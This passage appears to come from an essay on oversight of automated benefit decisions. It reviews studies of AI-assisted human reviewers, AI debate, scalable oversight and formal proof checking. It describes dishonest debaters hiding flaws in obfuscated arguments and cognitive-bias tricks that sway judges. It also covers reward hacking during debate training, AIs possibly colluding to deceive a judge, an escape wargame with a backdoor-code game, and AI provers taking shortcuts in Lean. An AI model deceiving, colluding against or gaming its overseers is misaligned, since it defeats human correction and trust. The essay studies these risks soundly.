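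Reviewers' accuracy depends heavily on what the assistant shows them. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of an assistant on sentences the AI checker was unsure about. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did very well when the verdict was correct, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The version that worked best showed only search results and quotations from web pages, and let raters reach their own conclusion.

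With this evidence, individual raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the checker had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger group of raters then used the evidence-only version, and sending them the 280 least certain sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

Some of the raters in the group that scored 91.3% had practised in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the gain. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Raters who were shown everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, were now less accurate than those who had no help.

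As in the earlier experiments on explanations, people seem to benefit most from something they can check, in this case a quotation from a web page.

### A caseworker with an AI assistant

These raters answered questions from scratch, whereas a caseworker reviewing a refusal must decide whether to overturn it. But if help affected her in the same way, it would change both rates in the break-even calculation. Task splitting reduced the share of questions people got right when the AI was wrong from about 36% to 22%, and the share they got wrong when the AI was right from about 22% to 11%. The break-even error rate fell from about 38% to 33%, an apparent improvement.

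Suppose those rates applied to 1,000 benefit decisions, 20 of them wrong, and that the caseworker's answer always replaced the software's.

| Caseworker | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 7 | 220 |
| With task splitting | 4 | 107 |

Real caseworkers would surely make fewer mistakes than this on routine claims, since the researchers chose hard questions, but the direction of the change matters more than the error rate. The assistant reduces the harm the caseworker does mainly by getting her to agree with the software more often, and the agency could reduce that harm further by not reviewing the decisions at all.

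The assistant helps people whom the software treated correctly, because it makes the caseworker less likely to overturn a correct decision. But a claimant whom the software wrongly refused needs a reviewer who can disagree with it, and the assistant lowers her chance of a correct answer from more than one in three to about one in five. The right to human review exists largely for people like her, so higher average accuracy is a poor reason to think that the assistant has strengthened that right.

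An agency could detect the problem by testing caseworkers on planted errors with and without the assistant, as a hospital could with its radiologists. The agency would need to report the results separately for cases the software got wrong. The EU's AI Act does not require complementarity, although Jain and colleagues describe it as a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14.

The agency could also change what the caseworker sees and when. She could read the file and write down her own view, then look at evidence the assistant has found, such as the payroll entry with the wrong date of birth, and only then see the software's reasons for refusing. Shi and colleagues suggest testing both parts of this, getting a person's judgment before showing any advice and giving her evidence without a verdict, particularly where the AI is confident but wrong. Hiding the result would be hard in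 an appeal, because the claimant is contesting a refusal. But the caseworker could still consider the claimant's reasoning before reading the software's.

If the agency uses the same model to decide claims and to help reviewers check those decisions, the model's advice will probably support many of the original mistakes.

AI can still help people who lack the knowledge to do a task well. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles who help clients with complicated benefit programmes. The chatbot improved the caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest client scenarios. The caseworkers used AI to give better advice, which is a different task from catching its errors. An average gain like this could also hide losses on the questions the chatbot gets wrong, as happened with task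 splitting.

### Two AI models make more similar mistakes

If AI help makes people agree with the AI, an agency might prefer to have a second AI check the first, but the two AIs may share more errors than an AI and an unaided person would. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap with a correlation that is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 on average between either model and unaided people.

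An ideal router would be right on 74.9% of the test questions when choosing between the two models, and on 78.1% to 79.1% when choosing between people and one of the models. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight question sets, even though Gemini was more accurate overall. The less accurate judge can therefore be the more useful reviewer if her mistakes differ from the model's and someone can tell when she is right.

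The differences were often systematic. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe orders that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People were also better at recognising when an AI trader had not deceived its manager, as Sonnet wrongly accused it in 31 cases that people judged correctly, and people made the opposite mistake in two. A reviewer who is good at spotting false accusations would be valuable in a fraud department, even if the software is better at finding fraud.

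AI help reduced this advantage. On detailed unsafe plans, people answered correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate lists and 84.9% with task splitting. A different AI model might complement Sonnet better than Gemini did, and models can also debate each other instead of only giving separate answers. But before an agency replaces its caseworkers with a second model, it should check whether the two models make the same mistakes.

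### Paid raters and deliberately hard questions

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, because combining their judgments helps little when one is almost perfect. They considered more than 40 question sets and kept only those on which a test model scored below 70%. They rejected one set about hidden flaws in computer code because the model was right 95.8% of the time. Because of this selection, the 12.7% opportunity is not an estimate of how often a caseworker could correct benefits software.

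The comparison between helped and unaided raters does not establish that the help caused the difference, because the researchers recruited each group in a separate study and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some of the decline in corrections could reflect differences in who took part. Those differences are unlikely to explain the whole decline, since corrections fell by a similar amount with both kinds of help, and Jain and colleagues also found that people relied too much on an AI's verdict when it came with reasons.

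A weaker assistant may also explain some of the decline. On factual and cultural questions, the AI that helped the raters could not search the web, but the AI they were compared with could. Candidate lists reduced accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points, perhaps because the assistant often suggested wrong answers that a search would have ruled out. An agency could avoid this problem by giving the assistant access to its records.

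The answer keys were also imperfect. The researchers accepted question sets if at least 90% of the labels were correct, so some apparent corrections may reflect mistakes in the key. In the set about users' preferences, the answer counted as right was the reply the original user had liked better, and raters did not see the earlier conversation that might have explained why.

All three studies used paid online raters, and Shi and colleagues paid theirs $15 for about an hour's work. Few probably had a caseworker's training, and none could phone a claimant. A professional who has that training and can make that call may be better at judging when to disagree with the AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in court decisions, describes a study of 62 judges deciding whom to release before trial, in which some judges did better than an algorithm's recommendations.

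The better judges seem to have picked out the useful parts of the additional information they had. They were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges against an adult and whose cases had aggravating conditions. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although having such an address predicted misbehavior poorly. Both groups were professionals with the power to overrule the algorithm, so a court would have to compare each judge's decisions with what defendants later did to find out which judges improved on the algorithm when they overruled it.

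## AI advocates and AI judges as a replacement for unaided review

A judge in a medical negligence case usually knows less about surgery than the surgeons who testify. She can still decide well if each side has an expert looking for mistakes in the other side's account, because then she only has to assess the alleged mistakes. The raters in the experiments on AI help had a single assistant, which mostly made them agree with the AI. A second AI that tries to prove the first one wrong might make reviewers better at disagreeing.

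Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues wanted to train AIs this way, hoping that honesty would be the winning strategy. An agency could also hold a debate about each contested decision, much like a hearing.

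The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because an AI that lies has to keep defending the lie with smaller claims until the judge can check one of them. Suppose the agency's AI says that the woman with the damaged spine worked 410 hours last year, according to 1,024 payroll entries, and her own AI says this is too many. No tribunal member will add up 1,024 entries, so the agency's AI has to state the total for each half of the list. If 410 is wrong, either the two totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too, and her AI says which. A wrong half is then split in the same way, and after ten splits a single entry is left, which the tribunal can compare with the original payslip. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers there are below a given limit.

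In theory, debate lets a judge with modest computing time settle harder problems than she could alone. By herself, she can solve the problems in a class called P. If one adviser gives her answers to check, she can settle those in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. Irving and colleagues proved that two debaters who play perfectly let her settle everything in PSPACE, which includes working out the best move in a board game of limited length. But the honest debater might need an infeasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount, even if the dishonest one has exponentially more.

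Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit at the start, and 74.4% if it didn't have to. An agency should therefore have to commit to its reasons for a refusal before the hearing, and should not be allowed to switch to new ones when the claimant disproves the first.

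### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe how a dishonest debater can avoid being caught. In their simplest example, a quick test shows that a huge number has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements must be false but can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then reply that the honest side's proof also contains a mistake somewhere.

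Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise this trick, but they found harder versions when people debated physics questions, such as one about an iceberg. The dishonest side built its case from many claims that sounded reasonable. If that side's answer was wrong, each claim had about an even chance of being true. The only reliable way to find the flaw was to check every claim.

The agency's AI could defend its 83% forecast in the same way. Suppose its argument has 200 steps and one is false. The claimant's AI, which has processed thousands of similar cases, rates 83% as very likely too high but can't identify the false step. If the tribunal checks ten steps at random, it has a 5% chance of finding the false one. If the forecast were sound, the same check would find no errors, and the two AIs could still disagree about whether the argument contained a mistake. The tribunal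 therefore usually couldn't tell whether the forecast was sound.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a flaw in it, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. Clever AIs do not necessarily solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short, while a version that a person could follow step by step is too long even for the AI to write out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 variant, prover–estimator debate, as theoretical work that aims to reduce the problem.

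### Debates in front of people and weaker AIs

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early success. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could not read. The AI debaters could read it, and a tool confirmed that their quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

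| Judges | No help | One AI adviser | Two AI debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

But Khan's judges may have gained mainly because the debaters showed them the right passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. Debate again beat a single adviser, but it clearly improved on judges answering alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, it helped little or not at all. Judges who could read the whole text did best. A tribunal can read the claimant's file, so it might gain less than Khan's judges did, unless the file is too long for anyone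 to read properly.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. An AI arguing alone convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and somewhat more of the right ones. AI assistants had the opposite effect on the paid raters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a tribunal, because the judges were ordinary people and no text was hidden from them. They chose between two statements on subjects few of them knew about, such as the history of supersonic airliners, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

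The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject, so the low starting point is partly deliberate. Even so, 57.6% is poor when guessing gives 50%, and a tribunal with that record would get more than four in ten appeals wrong.

Accuracy after the debate rose to 65.3% when the researchers combined people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Discussing the case did not improve accuracy, as 63.0% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Tribunal members could therefore vote separately before they confer. They could also ask for more evidence when they feel unsure, since people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

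A debater can also win with tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or a slanted first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The study included a manipulated debate only if it had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in a typical debate. But an AI trying to win has reason to look for the tricks that work.

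### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said without testing it.

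Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A reviewer of benefit decisions needs this kind of improvement, but a larger one. If the reviewer in the break-even example caught 58% of errors instead of 50% and still overturned 5% of correct decisions, her break-even error rate would fall only from 9.1% to 7.9%. She would still do more harm than good when reviewing software that is wrong 2% of the time. She also needs the agency's AI to help her avoid mistaken reversals.

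A single written objection provided most of the benefit in these experiments, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so many appeals might not need a long exchange. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests another way to simplify the process, which is to have the two AIs resolve their disagreement step by step. With one pair of AIs, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with a debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. An agency could have both AIs first list the facts they agree on, so that the tribunal hears only the disputed ones. However, the tribunal would then never examine a mistake that both AIs had accepted.

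Agencies would probably train their AIs to win, which can mislead a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for convincing a weaker AI judge that its answers to mathematics problems were right. During training, the model became more convincing and less accurate. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that answers were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But without a word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer texts. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain itself.

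### Oversight as the skill gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a difference in ability matters. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. AI models with different general ratings played four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system being overseen were 400 points above the first overseer, allowing for a chain of overseers that each check a slightly stronger model.

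| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At this gap, the debates would hardly help. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows, though debate levels off at around 50%.

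Some of the debate results are encouraging. On most question sets, judges with higher general ratings did better, and more capable debaters had no more success against them. The games were also much simpler than real oversight, and the models acted deceptively only because the researchers told them to. We can therefore infer little about a benefits tribunal from the exact percentages, but they are a reason to doubt that a fixed human judge can keep up with steadily improving advocates.

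### An AI advocate for a refused claimant

Suppose the agency refuses the woman with the damaged spine because its model estimates an 83% chance that she will return to work within a year. The state gives her an AI advocate as capable as the agency's system, and three human tribunal members hear both.

Her advocate asks about her treatment and learns that the hospital cancelled the operation planned for May. The advocate runs the agency's model again without the operation, and the forecast drops to 35%. The tribunal can't make such forecasts, but now it only has to decide whether the operation took place, and it can read the hospital's letter to find out.

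If there is no such fact, the hearing is much less useful. Her advocate reads the same records and puts her chance at 45%, while the agency's AI still puts it at 83%. The law would need a rule for deadlock. Legislators could decide that she gets the benefit for six months and the agency then reviews her claim again, on the ground that wrongly refusing her is worse than wrongly paying her. But her advocate would then have a reason to create deadlock, by insisting that the agency's argument contains a mistake that the advocate can't find. If deadlock favoured the agency, the agency's AI would have the same reason to make its arguments impossible to follow.

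For the hearing to be fair, her advocate must see her whole file and the rules, and be able to rerun the agency's model with different facts. If the model is a trade secret, the advocate could run it on a secure system controlled by the tribunal. The agency's AI should see every document she relies on, so that it can challenge a forgery. It should not see her conversations with her advocate, or she may hide things that would help her. The tribunal needs original documents, preferably straight from the hospital or employer, because Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. The woman needs a summary she can understand and the power to keep an argument out, because she may prefer to lose rather than have her history of depression discussed.

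She probably can't afford an advocate this capable, so the state would have to pay. The agency shouldn't choose it, since a weaker opponent would save the agency money. An independent body, such as the one that funds legal aid, could choose it and give both AIs the same computing budget. Irving and colleagues think the debaters must be closely matched, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

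Free advocates would also change who appeals. If every refused claimant's AI filed an appeal automatically, appeals would no longer be concentrated on the decisions most likely to be wrong. The advocate should therefore tell a claimant privately when the refusal looks right. If it does this well, contested decisions will contain more errors than they do now, because people who would never have dared to appeal will learn they have a case. The claimant must still be free to ignore the advice, since the advocate can be wrong.

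Using models from two unrelated developers would be safer than using one developer's model for both sides. Copies of one model are equally strong, which is why Irving and colleagues train debaters against copies of themselves, but they also have the same blind spots. If the model has wrongly learned that most people with this injury recover within a year, neither side will dispute it. A single developer might also earn far more from the agency than from claimants' advocates, and one update could weaken every advocate in the country on the same day. Engels and colleagues add that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive a judge instead of competing. Even models from different companies share many errors, so a safer arrangement would also have someone regularly plant errors in test cases to see whether the advocates find them.

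### AI as the judge

The human tribunal is the least capable participant in this hearing, at least at forecasting, so an agency might want to replace it with an AI. Carro and colleagues' results offer some support for this. GPT-5.2 was right about 84.9% of the statements before reading the debates and 90.4% afterwards, compared with 57.6% for people. GPT-5.2 had an advantage, since it may have learned about the subjects in training and the researchers had not selected it for holding false beliefs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, became less accurate, falling from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance.

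AI judges do much worse when a question has no factual answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The researchers had scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark's 92 comparisons are limited to those in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree about 77% of the time.

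Most of the other models scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. With so few comparisons, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance here, so their greater general capability evidently did not make them better judges of research.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 gave a considered opinion, because the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. The test has a more serious limit as a guide to AI judges because it counts agreement with researchers as success, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. A benefits agency would have the same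 problem if it tested an AI judge against its caseworkers' past decisions.

Other evidence is mixed. At RAND, an AI grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. *IDEAlign* (2026) tested ways of comparing AI models' ideas with those of education experts. It found that an AI judge beat the other automatic methods but fell short of the experts, and it recommends using AI judges to sort cases for human review, not to replace it.

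An AI judge may also favour work like its own. In the 2024 debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated arguments by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lower than expected. They suspected a form of self-preference bias, the tendency of a model to rate its own texts above those of other models, which Panickssery and colleagues had described earlier that year. If the same model writes the refusal and decides the appeal, a claimant who wrote her own letter could start at a disadvantage. The tribunal could have a neutral program rewrite both sides' arguments in the same style, but this would not remove a bias towards the model's own way of reasoning.

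### Who reviews the AI reviewer

An AI judge also has a break-even error rate. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong decisions and overturns only 2% of correct ones, far better than the human reviewer in the earlier example. Its break-even rate is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. If it reviewed all 10,000 decisions of a system that gets 200 wrong, it would correct 180 wrong decisions and overturn 196 correct ones. If it heard only the 1,000 appeals, 100 of them justified, it would correct 90 and wrongly overturn 18. Even a very good AI reviewer is therefore more useful for hearing appeals than for reviewing every decision.

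Someone has to test the AI judge to know these rates. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, found that a model's general rating did not predict how well it rejected wrong answers. The centre then used a few sets of human-marked answers to measure and correct for each AI judge's tendency to accept or reject too much. With five such sets, the largest remaining error was 1.2%, half that of the best panel of 14 models. People can therefore keep some control over an AI judge without outperforming it on each case, as long as they have enough cases with reliable answers.

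An agency could also appoint several AI judges, but it would have to choose them carefully, because when all the judges are copies of one model, the majority tends to win whether or not it is right. Carro and colleagues gave panels of seven AI judges conflicting beliefs and let them discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and adopted one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time.

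Article 22 of the GDPR would still require a human in many of these cases, no matter how many models took part. Appeals also settle disputes about values that accuracy tests don't cover. But the human could leave most of the forecasting to the AI judge and concentrate on whether it has the right facts.

The people who test the AI judge may have few reliable answers to check it against. An agency can wait a year to see whether a claimant returned to work, but its own decision affects the outcome. A woman it refuses may go back to work in pain because she has no other income, and the agency would then record the refusal as correct.

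## Mathematical proofs that referees cannot follow

Mathematicians can test an AI's work more easily than a benefits agency can, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, whoever produced it. They needed such checks in the autumn of 2026, when AI began producing proofs faster than people could read them.

Journals and conferences normally ask *referees*, specialists in the same field, to read a paper and look for mistakes before it is accepted. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, put the total at 722 papers, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving one of the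 results. She found OpenAI's paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". A day after the release, hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the proofs.

Human referees also miss errors. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers when it used AI to translate a famous proof about finite groups into a form that a computer could check. All the errors were minor and correctable.

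### Matrix multiplication and invariant subspaces

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The textbook method for two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ multiplications. Researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The exponent cannot fall below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the final value.

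On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page paper, written by an internal model, that proves the exponent is exactly 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, for grids with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the textbook method takes a trillion steps and the best possible method takes a billion. Researchers who expected an exponent of 2 had hoped for 100 million steps.

The first half of the proof is a method that reaches 9/4. OpenAI published it in October, and several mathematicians have since proved the same result in their own ways. The second half, in the November paper, shows that no method can do better. If a faster one existed, it could be used to shrink certain networks that test whether a list contains repeats, making them smaller than the paper proves they can be.

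The second result concerns rules that move the points of a space. When a globe spins, points on its axis stay on the axis, and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane. Mathematicians call the axis and the plane *invariant subspaces*. A Hilbert space here is a version of ordinary space with infinitely many dimensions. For decades, mathematicians wondered whether every well-behaved rule on such a space has an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space.

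The answer is no. In a paper Anthropic posted on 2 December, an internal Claude model constructs a rule that has no such part. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, notes that the argument takes only five pages. Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

Both proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. The website Go Check Yourself reruns such checks. Its *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separately written checkers confirmed the subspace proof. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that two checkers accepted the matrix proof, which runs to 257,771 lines.

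### How a computer checks a proof

*Formal verification* means using a small trusted program to check that a proof or a piece of software meets an exactly stated specification. First, someone writes the statement and a definition of every term in a language that leaves no room for interpretation. Then a person or an AI writes the proof as a series of steps, each small enough to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finally, the trusted program, called a *kernel*, checks each step against the rule meant to justify it and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

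One example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is always even. By definition, a whole number *x* is even if *x* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.

| Step | Statement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* = 2*m* | *a* is even |
| 2 | *b* = 2*n* | *b* is even |
| 3 | *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* | Substitute steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) | Distributive law |
| 5 | *a* + *b* is even | Definition, with *k* = *m* + *n* |

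If step 4 had 2(*m* × *n*) on the right, the kernel would reject it, because the distributive law does not produce that expression. This check does not depend on why anyone cares about even numbers or where the argument is heading.

Formal proofs of harder theorems get very long. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days when they formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. A kernel can check a proof of that length, but no referee could read it.

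### Why a weak checker is enough

Checking a proof in this form takes no insight, even if finding it took great ingenuity. A longer proof only takes more computing time to check, so it doesn't matter if the checker is less capable than the prover. A kernel would check all 200 steps in the debate example, where a tribunal that checked ten had a 5% chance of finding the false one.

If the kernel has no bugs, it catches every invalid proof and never rejects a valid one, so its break-even error rate is zero. Its catch rate also does not fall as the prover's mistakes become subtler.

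Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, gives an example of a very wide gap. He calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics and could not have refereed the paper whose theorem he asked Claude to formalise. He mostly encouraged Claude to keep going, and after three weeks he had a finished proof of over 100,000 lines in the proof checker Isabelle.

Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's developers fixed a serious one in 2026. It therefore helps to check a proof with several kernels written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. An AI prover may also take shortcuts. Lean lets an author leave a placeholder for a missing part of a proof, or add an assumption and build on it, so Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, recommends extra tests for AI-written code. Go Check Yourself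 found that both proofs contained no placeholders and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a theorem because the proof checker Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. He is right that the believer hasn't seen why the theorem is true. But a sceptic can rerun the check on her own computer, with a kernel she chooses, which she can't do with a referee's judgment.

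The evidence so far favours proof-checking software such as Lean. Xena reports that around 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

### Whether the statement means what people think

Suppose someone typing the definition of "even" left out the 2, so that *x* counts as even if *x* = *k* for some whole number *k*. Every whole number is now even. The theorem is still true and the kernel accepts a proof of it, but we learn nothing about even numbers from it. An assumption that nothing satisfies causes a similar problem. Any theorem about claimants who are both under 18 and over 65 is true, whatever its conclusion, because no such claimants exist.

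Only someone who knows what the statement should mean can find such mistakes. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes all the proofs. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a notice that people still need to check whether its formal statements match the original papers.

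For the subspace problem, the auditors had to check that the Lean statement was about Hilbert spaces. In the 1980s, mathematicians had already found rules without invariant subspaces in the wider family of Banach spaces, so a proof about those would have been correct but not new. The auditors also deleted "closed", a technical condition on the subspaces, from the statement. The proof then failed, as it should have, because the altered statement is false.

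Maier compared the matrix paper with its formal version and found a small difference. The paper's main theorem covers methods that use division, but the Lean statement allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A 1973 result by Volker Strassen largely closes this gap, since he showed that removing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems such as the real numbers. The Lean version also leaves out the paper's minimum number of operations for each size of grid.

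Maier could find the missing division by reading one short file instead of 111 pages of argument. Formal verification therefore leaves people much less to check, but they need to know the subject to check it. Traytel would do better to ask his second cousin, who helped write the original paper, whether the Lai–Shkolnikov–Soner theorem on his screen is the right one.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

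A checked proof can contain important ideas that nobody has noticed. While proving its matrix result, OpenAI's model also proved that its networks for finding repeats in a list must grow faster than the list. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that the same must then be true of circuits made of ordinary logic gates. Researchers had been trying to prove something like this since the 1970s. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that nobody at OpenAI had noticed this implication. Checking the proof with the kernel could not have revealed it, because the kernel only checks the statement it receives.

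DeMillo and Lipton have argued since 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using it. They call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution", because unread proofs compete for limited human attention. Their argument has become hard to defend as a claim about correctness, since kernels now check proofs more thoroughly than any reader could, but it is stronger as a claim about understanding. Even so, outsiders spotted the result about circuits within ten days of publication, so releasing a proof before anyone understands it can also help people to understand it.

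Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives a practical reason to make the effort, since mathematicians who understand the new ideas could use them for other things. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) already explains the October method for human readers, and Cătălin Badea has written a similar guide to the subspace counterexample.

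### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules to protect this kind of understanding. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 submissions in early November, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

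Each author may now appear on at most five papers, so the committee has time to discuss them properly. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, which makes people stand behind their work and should discourage unfinished drafts. Reviewers can also use AI to check a public paper without breaching confidentiality.

Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work on camera, though they may use AI to prepare the slides. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, so a paper with a flawless Lean proof could be rejected. A clear speaker could also give a good talk about a false theorem, because the video tests whether a person understands the work, and only the kernel tests whether the proof is valid.

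The video is an imperfect test. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow worries that it will hurt non-native English speakers. Viewers also can't ask the speaker questions. Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty has proposed something closer to an oral exam for hiring. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test the candidate's understanding of them, for example in a blackboard talk.

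### Dividing a benefit decision

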